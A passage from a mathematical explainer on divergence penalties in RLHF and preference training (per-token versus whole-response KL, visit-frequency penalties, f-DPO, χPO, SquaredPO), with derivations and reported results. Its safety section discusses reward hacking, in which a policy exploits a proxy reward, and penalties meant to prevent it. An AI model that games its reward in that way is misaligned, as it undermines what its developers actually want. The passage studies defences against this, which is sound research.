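| Chi-squared | whole response | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Chi-squared | each token | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Forward KL | whole response | 0.623 | 0.643 | 0.591 |
| Forward KL | each token | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Under the whole-response chi-squared penalty, the probabilities for the second token depend on the reward from the first. Choosing a one as the second token doubles the response's weight after a zero, from 0.5 to 1, but raises it by only half after a one, from 1 to 1.5. Under forward KL, the proportional increase is larger after a one than after a zero, because the weights grow faster than exponentially with reward.

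The two versions agree for reverse KL because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratios add:

log(π(y)/π0(y)) = Σ log(π(y_t|h_t)/π0(y_t|h_t)),

where h_t is everything before token t. Averaging over responses from π gives the whole-response KL on the left and the expected sum of the per-token KLs on the right. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states this identity as a lemma. Forward KL splits in a similar way, but the average is over prefixes from the base policy. A per-token penalty averages over prefixes from the new policy, so the two forward KL problems differ.

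Chi-squared divergence doesn't add up across tokens like this, and the gap between the per-token sum and the whole-response divergence can become very large. Suppose the response has 100 binary tokens, with the same β and the same rule for the reward. The per-token policy still chooses a one 62.5 percent of the time. Its per-token divergences sum to 3.1, but its whole-response divergence is 214, because the token ratios multiply. The whole-response penalty therefore allows much less change from the base policy. Its optimal policy averages only 56.3 ones per response and never produces a response with fewer than 50, although 46 percent of the base policy's responses have fewer than 50. A developer who finds a β that works for one version therefore learns little about which β would work for the other.

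### What does a per-token penalty optimize in training?

Descriptions of RLHF use both versions of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a KL divergence between distributions of whole responses, then estimates it with a log ratio at each token. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines it as the expected KL at the states the new policy reaches. The two are equal by the identity above. The reward model scores only complete responses, so open-source implementations assign the score to the last token, as *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) notes.

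A method that subtracts β log(π/π0) at each token therefore optimizes both the whole-response and per-token reverse KL objectives, provided that the value it assigns to each token includes the undiscounted penalties on all later tokens.

A method can miss the optimal policy if it adds the token penalties to the training loss and treats the sampled prefixes as fixed, because it then ignores the penalties that later tokens will incur. Suppose that a two-token sequence earns a reward of 2 if both tokens are ones and 0 otherwise, with β = 1. Under the optimal policy, the first token is a one with probability 0.807. Such a method instead settles on 0.853.

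*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses another token-level objective, which values a partial response at the average reward the base model would earn by finishing it. In this example, the first token is a one with probability 0.731, because the method doesn't account for the new policy choosing the second token better than the base model would. The paper describes its token-level problem as more restrictive than the whole-response problem behind RLHF.

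If a developer replaces the per-token reverse KL with a per-token chi-squared divergence, the method optimizes only the per-step problem. To get the whole-response chi-squared policy, the developer has to multiply the ratios of all the tokens to get the response's weight u, then subtract β(u − 1) from the response's reward.

### When the environment is random

The whole-response formula assumes that the policy controls everything it reweights. This holds when a language model generates every token of its response, but not when an agent's interaction also includes search results or user replies.

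Suppose an agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a coin flip that gives a reward of 0 or 2. The base policy chooses each option half the time, and the penalty is reverse KL with β = 1. Both options have an average reward of 1, so the optimal policy also chooses each half the time. Applying the formula to complete outcomes would instead give the coin flip 60.7 percent of the probability. It would also require the coin flip to give 2 in 88 percent of cases, but a policy can't change the coin's odds.

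The per-step formula avoids this error because Q averages over what the environment might do before ψ is applied.

### A penalty on visit frequencies

Belousov and Peters apply the penalty to the visit frequencies d(s,a), the fraction of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. They consider an agent that acts indefinitely and maximizes its average reward per step:

maximize Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) − β Σ d0(s,a) f(d(s,a)/d0(s,a)),

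where d0 holds the frequencies under the base policy. The frequencies must be non-negative and sum to one. They must also be consistent with the environment, so that the agent enters each state as often as it is there:

Σ_a' d(s',a') = Σ d(s,a) p(s'|s,a) for every state s',

where p(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to s' and the right-hand sum runs over all states and actions.

The derivation is the single-decision one with an extra Lagrange multiplier v(s) for each state. These multipliers act as a value function. They combine with the reward to form the advantage

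A_v(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s),

which measures how much better the action is than the state's value would suggest. The solution is

d(s,a) = d0(s,a) ψ((A_v(s,a) − λ)/β).

The weight formula therefore holds with the advantage in place of the reward, and with one λ for all states. To get the policy, divide by the total for the state:

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) ψ((A_v(s,a) − λ)/β) / Σ_b π0(b|s) ψ((A_v(s,b) − λ)/β).

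The denominator is the factor by which the policy changes the time spent in state s. Dividing by it doesn't repeat the misplaced-normalizer error, because v and λ already make the frequencies valid.

### Fitting the value function

To find v and λ, Belousov and Peters minimize the dual, which is the earlier upper bound with advantages in place of rewards:

λ + β E_d0[f*((A_v − λ)/β)].

Each divergence therefore comes with its own way of fitting the value function. In the two simplest cases, λ drops out:

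| Penalty | Choose v to minimize | Weight of each state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β log E_d0[exp(A_v/β)] | exp((A_v − λ)/β) |
| Chi-squared, no clipping | E_d0[(A_v − J0)²]/(2β) | 1 + (A_v − J0)/β |

J0 is the average reward under the base policy. The log-sum-exp fit for reverse KL responds most to large positive advantages, while the squared fit treats advantages above and below J0 alike.

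Many reinforcement learning methods fit values by least squares and then raise each action's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. Belousov and Peters interpret this as an implicit chi-squared penalty. The match is imperfect because the chi-squared fit squares each action's advantage, while the classical mean squared Bellman error averages over actions before squaring. In their 2019 version, the policy step also matches the usual one exactly only if β equals the average return.

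In *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) extend the link to other losses. Let e be the error in the value equation for one state and action, which is the advantage in the discounted setting. They show that minimizing f*(e) − e corresponds to an f-divergence penalty on visit frequencies. For chi-squared this loss is e²/2, and for reverse KL it is exp(e) − 1 − e, which is larger for positive errors than for negative ones of the same size. To show this, they drop the requirement that weights be non-negative, much as Ma and colleagues did.

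They study offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset whose visit frequencies serve as d0. They argue that a single level of caution is too conservative when people of different skill collected the data. Their flexible divergence joins two generators at a chosen weight, so it can penalize weights above and below that point differently. The generators' values and slopes must match at the join to keep f' continuous and invertible. They report improvements over the original algorithms on some difficult simulated robot datasets.

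In continuous environments, an agent rarely visits the same state twice, so Belousov and Peters estimate the average over next states from a single sample. They point out that this amounts to assuming a deterministic environment. Under reverse KL, this causes the coin-flip error above, because the method applies the exponential to each lucky or unlucky outcome before averaging.

### Why visit frequencies can matter for safety

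A small change in action probabilities can greatly change which states an agent visits. Suppose an agent acts for 100 steps, and the base policy has a 0.1 percent chance of an irreversible mistake at each step. If a new policy raises this chance to 1 percent, the share of time spent after the mistake rises from 4.9 to 37 percent. The per-step reverse KL, averaged over the 100 steps, is 0.009, but the KL between the visit frequencies is about 0.50.

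A per-step penalty and a visit-frequency penalty differ in how they treat state frequencies. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a per-step entropy penalty, written in terms of visit frequencies, is a conditional entropy. It measures how the agent acts in each state but not how often it reaches that state. For reverse KL, the visit-frequency penalty equals the average per-step penalty plus the KL divergence between the state frequencies of the agent's policy and the reference policy.

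Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that this extra term helps to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a proxy reward but does worse than the base policy on the true one. They assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions the base policy visits. Let G and G' be the gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. They prove that

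G ≥ (1/ρ)(G' − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)),

where χ² is twice the scaled chi-squared divergence between the visit frequencies. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee in general.

We can apply the bound to responses A, B and C by treating the choice as a one-step task. If C's true reward is 0 instead of 3, the correlation is 0.286. Maximizing the bound gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.48 and 0.52. The bound guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.40, and the actual average is 0.48, compared with 0.3 for the base policy. The optimal weights are still linear and clipped, because the square root of the divergence in the bound only changes the effective β, to 0.56 here.

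In practice, nobody knows ρ exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some problems no policy makes the bound positive, even though a better policy exists. Their method needs a second neural network to estimate the ratios of visit frequencies, because these ratios have no simple formula.

The experiments compared the penalties in five environments, with five training runs per setting. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better. The visit-frequency columns use the frequencies of state-action pairs.

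| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Per-step reverse KL | Per-step chi-squared | Visit-frequency reverse KL | Visit-frequency chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
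| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

For insulin dosing, per-step penalties did not improve on the base policy, while visit-frequency penalties cut the loss by about a third. In the chatbot test, the difference between chi-squared and reverse KL was smaller than the spread among the reverse KL runs. Each result uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer with only the proxy could not identify. But visit-frequency penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

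The chatbot row has no visit-frequency results because Laidlaw and colleagues treat a whole response as one action. The policy then doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so penalizing visit frequencies is the same as penalizing responses. They expected the two penalties to differ once developers trained language models over several turns of conversation or with tools, where one response affects the model's next input.

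## Can the formula be read backwards to train a model, and what have the tests found?

The formula turns rewards into a policy, and we can also use it to turn a policy into rewards. For every option with positive probability, the stationarity condition gives

r(a) = β f'(π(a)/π0(a)) + λ.

The optimal policy therefore determines every reward up to an additive constant λ, which is the same for all responses to a prompt. For example, the chi-squared policy for A, B and C with β = 1 has weights 0.4, 1.4 and 3.4, so its slopes u − 1 are −0.6, 0.4 and 2.4. The gaps between these slopes are 1 and 2, matching the gaps between the rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

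Training from comparisons needs only the gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). They prefer C to B 88 percent of the time, for instance, because the gap is 2. Subtracting two rewards for the same prompt removes λ, so

P(y preferred to z) = σ(β f'(u(y)) − β f'(u(z))).

Wang and colleagues replace the optimal policy in this equation with the network in training, and adjust the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

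−log σ(β f'(u(w)) − β f'(u(l))).

They call this method f-DPO. With reverse KL, it becomes direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Computing the loss requires only the probabilities that the network and the base model give to the two responses, so training needs no reward model, sampling or normalizing constant.

A response with weight u has an implied reward of β f'(u), which depends on the penalty. The table omits constants, which cancel in the loss, and uses the common Jensen–Shannon generator.

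| Penalty | Implied reward | Rate of change with log u |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β log u | β |
| Forward KL | −β/u | β/u |
| Jensen–Shannon | β log(u/(1 + u)) | β/(1 + u) |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | β(u + log u) | β(1 + u) |

The last column is β divided by the sensitivity of the weight to its reward. Under forward KL, raising the preferred response's weight from 1 to infinity adds only β to its implied reward, but lowering the rejected response's weight towards zero reduces its implied reward without limit. The loss therefore falls mainly when the network makes rejected responses less likely. The mixed penalty gives a much stronger incentive to raise the weights of preferred responses.

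### Why the slope at zero must be infinite

Clipping a probability to zero loses information about the reward. With β = 0.5, the chi-squared policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.45 and 0.55. The inverse formula still recovers the gap of 2 between B and C, but it gives a gap of 0.75 between A and B instead of the true gap of 1. Any reward for A up to 0.25 leads to the same policy, so the policy isn't enough to determine that the reward is 0.

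Training with the plain chi-squared loss then converges to the wrong policy, even with unlimited data. Matching all the preference rates at β = 0.5 would require weights of −0.2, 1.8 and 5.8, but no policy can have a negative weight. If the compared responses come from the base policy, the loss is lowest at probabilities of about 0, 0.48 and 0.52.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider continuous functions f whose slope is continuous above zero and has a limit at zero. They prove that the f-DPO loss follows from the penalized problem if and only if that limit is minus infinity. They also show that f need not be convex. When the limit is minus infinity, every optimal policy gives all responses positive probability and so satisfies the stationarity condition. Convexity was needed only to guarantee that a policy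 satisfying the condition is a maximum.

### χPO and its guarantee

χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses the mixed penalty, which never clips. Its loss is

−log σ(clip[β φ(u(w)) − β φ(u(l))]), with φ(u) = u + log u.

True rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the clip limits the difference to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max. The only other change from DPO is the u added to log u.

The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each of n comparisons come from the base policy, that the network can represent the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, and that differences in implied reward are bounded. Let J be the average true reward, without a penalty, and let π̂ be the trained policy. Then, with high probability, for every policy π* that we might compare it with,

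J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ a constant × (ε√C + βC + ε²/β), where C = 1 + 2D.

Here D is the chi-squared divergence of π* from the base policy, and ε measures the reward error under the base policy and shrinks as 1/√n. The term βC is the loss from caution, and ε²/β is the loss from exploiting reward errors. Setting β = ε/√C balances them and gives a total proportional to ε√C. If we don't know C in advance, setting β = ε gives the slightly worse rate εC.

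The last term matters most because it doesn't depend on how far the trained policy moves. Any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for its own implied reward, since it satisfies the stationarity condition by construction. The proof therefore treats χPO's policy as the result of maximizing a learned reward under the mixed penalty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the chi-squared section, the learned reward can overstate the policy's value by at most about ε√(1 + 2D), where D is now the trained policy's own divergence. The penalty subtracts at least βD. The difference, ε√(1 + 2D) − βD, is never more than ε²/(2β) + β/2, whatever D is. A KL penalty doesn't give such a bound because it can stay small while the chi-squared divergence is very large.

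An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. A safe response has base probability 1/2 and reward 0.5. Two rare responses each have base probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the training data. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. A fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0. With n = 100, there is a 13 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the data contain no evidence about which one is good.

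Suppose it guesses wrong. With β = 0.1, the reverse KL policy produces the bad rare response 60 percent of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.20, less than the base policy's 0.255. The mixed-penalty policy produces it 3 percent of the time and earns 0.47. The mixed penalty is stronger at equal β, so a fairer comparison uses the best β for each method. The average true reward is then about 0.42 for reverse KL and 0.48 for the mixed penalty, compared with 0.5 for always giving the safe response.

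The guarantee describes how performance improves with data, but a developer can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect. The error ε includes a factor of e^(2R_max), so the required number of comparisons grows as e^(4R_max), which is about 160,000 when R_max = 3. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. They also consider preferences that need not come from any reward, as when people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. They prove that in this setting no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy we want to match.

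### First tests of f-DPO

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They compared f-DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran with four penalty strengths. For a given divergence from the base model, f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even though PPO trained on the true reward.

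PPO was unstable when the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty was subtracted from the reward. For a sampled response, the forward KL term is t log t, where t = π0/π. If the new policy makes a response 100 times less likely, this term is 460, while the reverse KL term has a size of only 4.6. PPO has to predict future rewards minus penalties, and terms this large make prediction difficult. Moving the penalty from the reward to the training loss helped.

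Their main comparison of divergences used Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, and Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons that the trained model ranks as people did. To measure variety, they generated 25 responses per prompt. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between responses, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-2 is the share of word pairs that are distinct. The table gives α in the convention used here.

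| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Training with reverse KL gives the highest accuracy and the least variety, while forward KL gives the lowest accuracy and the most variety. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can trade accuracy against variety by choosing the divergence.

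The evidence is stronger for the overall trend than for the exact order. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 comparisons. The standard error would then be about 3 percentage points, and the gap between reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon would be a single comparison. The Jensen–Shannon penalty was also half as strong as the others for small steps, because of the scale of its generator.

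It is also unclear whether the variety comes from the shape of the penalty or from the model learning less. Forward KL's accuracy is only 4 points above chance, and a model that has barely changed would keep most of the base model's variety. As we saw earlier, the optimal policy under forward KL isn't always the more varied one.

Developers can also increase variety by raising the sampling temperature, which makes each word choice more random. Under reverse KL, raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 increased distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, a far larger change than any in the table. However, distinct-2 doesn't measure quality, and text sampled at a high temperature may be less coherent.

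On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated the Jensen–Shannon model above the reverse KL model, even though the Jensen–Shannon model had lower accuracy. It also rated the f-DPO models as comparable to or better than their PPO counterparts.

Wang and colleagues also examined calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration got worse as training went on, and a larger β limited the decline. They prove that the expected calibration error can rise by at most 2√(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the two models for a single prompt. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when D is below 1/8.

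### χPO against DPO

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4o to judge its summaries against a baseline. They call the evaluation preliminary. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
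| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

DPO and χPO performed about equally well at the usual setting for DPO, which is one pass over the data with β = 0.05. χPO did much better when training ran longer or β was too small. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is more tolerant of poor settings, but it doesn't show that the best χPO model is better than the best DPO model.

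The collapse of DPO at β = 0.005 follows from the implied rewards. To raise the implied reward gap by 1, DPO must multiply the ratio between the two weights by e^200, while under χPO it is enough to raise the preferred response's weight from 1 to about 196. If each pair appears in the data with only one label, both losses keep falling as the gap grows, so DPO keeps increasing the ratio towards such extremes throughout training.

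χPO's penalty is twice as strong as DPO's near the base policy, but this explains only part of its advantage. After four passes, χPO at β = 0.005 had a win rate of 51.6 percent, while DPO had 38.0 percent even with a β ten times larger.

Pipano and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and β = 0.01. They added their own method, SquaredPO, which uses the non-convex generator (log u)²/2. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 512 posts with those of the original model.

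| Passes through the data | SquaredPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

DPO again got worse with longer training, and χPO held up better. But no method clearly improved on the original model, since the highest win rate was 51.8 percent. After one pass through the training data, the methods were nearly tied on two general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, SquaredPO, χPO and DPO had length-corrected win rates of 29.2, 29.3 and 29.6 percent.

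Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO. They also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Both studies used the same summarization dataset and a GPT-4 model as judge, so the evidence that χPO resists overtraining comes from a narrow range of tasks.

### When preferred responses become less likely

The f-DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implied rewards, so it can fall while the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Pipano and colleagues designed SquaredPO to reduce it. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6 percent lost more in each of the next three passes in their DPO runs, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO.

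They explain the difference by where f has its minimum. They prove that a penalty covering only the responses in the data leads to the same f-DPO loss as the full penalty. If f is smallest at a weight c of at most 1, and some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy under this narrower penalty gives every response in the data a weight of at most c. For u log u, c is 1/e, or about 0.37. They therefore recommend generators whose minimum is at a weight of 1 or more.

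This condition can't distinguish one loss from another, because it depends on how we write the generator. The generators u log u and u log u − u + 1 give identical DPO losses, but the first has its minimum at 0.37 and the second at 1. Adding other multiples of u − 1 can move the minimum to any weight we like. So the theory doesn't explain why SquaredPO did better than DPO.

Pipano and colleagues' other explanation is more convincing. SquaredPO's implied reward is β log(u)/u, where u is the response's weight, so it acts like DPO with a β that grows as a response loses probability. A small drop in the rejected response's weight then creates a large gap in implied reward. But the implied reward rises only until u reaches e, about 2.72, and then falls. A response with weight 10 has a lower implied reward than one with weight 2, so ranking responses by weight can give a different order from ranking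 them by implied reward.

### Matching a fixed target is a different problem

f-DPG, the method of Go and colleagues mentioned at the start, trains a policy π to minimize D_f(π‖p), where p is a target distribution that the user specifies. The ideal solution is π = p for every strictly convex f, whereas the solution to the penalized problem depends on f.

In f-DPG, the choice of f affects which policy fits best when the model can't represent the target. Suppose the target is the reverse KL policy for A, B and C, with probabilities 0.175, 0.238 and 0.587, but the model always makes A twice as likely as B. Minimizing D_KL(p‖π) gives C a probability of 0.587, while minimizing D_KL(π‖p) gives it 0.615. The choice can also affect how quickly and smoothly training reaches the target.

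The two problems coincide for reverse KL with the exponential policy as the target, because

E_π[r] − β D_KL(π‖π0) = β log Z − β D_KL(π‖p), where p = π0 exp(r/β)/Z.

Maximizing the left side is the same as minimizing the divergence from p, even for a limited model. Experiments with f-DPG therefore compare ways of approaching a fixed policy, not the policies that different penalties produce.

### How much data does each penalty need?

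A learner that estimates rewards from comparisons will make errors, so its policy will fall short of the maximum of the penalized objective. Under reverse KL with β = 1, overestimating C's reward by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0012, and an overestimate of 0.2 lowers it by 0.0047. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the shortfall because the objective is flat at its maximum.

This is the main reason Wu and colleagues can prove logarithmic regret. They bound the shortfall by an average squared reward error, multiplied by 1/β and by the largest sensitivity ψ'/ψ. After t comparisons, squared errors are typically of order 1/t, which sums to order log T over T rounds. In each round, their learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the previous policy, then refits the reward model. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses it is uncertain about. The bound also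 depends on the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, and it assumes that this set is finite and contains the true reward.

Computing the bonus can take a lot of computation, so they also propose a method without one. It samples mainly in proportion to π0ψ', which is largest for responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to their reward estimates. Its final shortfall shrinks as 1/T. In simulations with ten actions, this method did better than the one with the bonus. Sampling from the current policy also did well, because a penalized policy is already random enough to explore.

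Offline learning is harder because the data are fixed. Wu and colleagues credit Zhao and colleagues with proving that, under reverse KL, the number of samples needed for a shortfall of ε grows only as 1/ε if the data cover the optimal policy well.

For some penalties, we can show that even this coverage is unnecessary. Suppose f'' is at least m at every weight. Let u be the optimal weights for the true reward r and û the weights for the estimate r̂. Because û is optimal for r̂ and f is curved at least this much, switching from û to u lowers the objective under r̂ by at least (βm/2) E_π0[(u − û)²]. The shortfall under the true reward is therefore at most

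E_π0[(u − û)(r − r̂)] − (βm/2) E_π0[(u − û)²] ≤ E_π0[(r − r̂)²]/(2βm).

The right side involves errors only under the base policy, where developers can collect data most easily. The argument covers chi-squared, for which m = 1, and the mixed penalty, whose f'' is 1 + 1/u, but not reverse KL, whose f'' is 1/u and has no positive lower bound.

We can subtract the average error first, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy. If C's true reward is 0 and the estimate is 3, the variance of the error is 0.81, so the shortfall under chi-squared with β = 1 is at most 0.405, which is also the actual shortfall. But these results all concern the penalized objective, so a small shortfall doesn't guarantee a high true reward when the penalty is large.

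### Building the weight function into the policy

A softmax output layer can represent the exponential policy directly, but it has to imitate the others. The f-softargmax of Roulet and colleagues replaces the exponential with ψ. Given a score θ(a) for each option, it sets

π(a) = π0(a) ψ(θ(a) − μ),

where μ makes the probabilities sum to one. Under a penalty with the same f, the pairing that Labbi and colleagues use, the optimal scores are simply r(a)/β, up to a constant.

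The choice of ψ changes how fast each score learns. If no option is clipped, the derivative of the penalized objective with respect to θ(a) is

T(a) (r(a) − βθ(a) − m̄), where T(a) = π0(a) ψ'(θ(a) − μ)

and m̄ is the average of r − βθ, weighted by T. In the α-family, T(a) is π0(a)u^(2−α). Suppose C has base probability 0.1 and its weight has mistakenly fallen to 0.01. Then T is 0.001 for softmax, 0.01 for α = 1.5 and 0.1 for chi-squared, so C recovers much faster under the last two. If C's weight falls all the way to zero, however, its gradient disappears under both, even though its score still exists.

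With this parameterization, f-DPO trains an ordinary reward model. When no response is clipped, the implied reward is βθ(a) minus a constant, so the loss is −log σ(βθ(w) − βθ(l)) for every f. The choice of f affects only how the scores become probabilities. Training on the scores would also avoid the problem with plain chi-squared, because a clipped response keeps its score. But a standard language model scores tokens, not whole responses, and computing μ would require an estimate over all possible responses.

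### Why differences between trained models don't test the formula

The f-DPO loss is lowest at the formula's optimum for every penalty with an infinite slope at zero, provided that the comparisons cover every response, the data are unlimited, and the network can represent any policy. In practice, the data contain only a few responses to each prompt, so the loss leaves most of the policy undetermined.

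Suppose the data compare only A and B, and people prefer B 73 percent of the time, as their rewards imply. With β = 1, DPO fits these data perfectly if B is 1.36 times as likely as A. The probabilities of A, B and C could be 0.382, 0.518 and 0.1; 0.008, 0.012 and 0.98; or the optimal 0.175, 0.238 and 0.587. All three give the same loss, so which one training produces depends on the network, the optimizer and when training stops.

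We also can't tell whether a trained policy matches the formula by inspecting the policy alone. As in the proof for χPO, every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for its own implied reward. A poor model may therefore have the right weights for a badly estimated reward. We need to know the reward independently to detect a departure from the formula.

The language-model experiments above compare complete training methods, which differ at once in the penalty, its effective strength, how the network generalizes and when training stops. A cleaner test would train on a small set of responses with known rewards until the loss stops falling, then compare the resulting probabilities with the formula's. To compare penalties as well, it would scale the generators equally and vary β for each.
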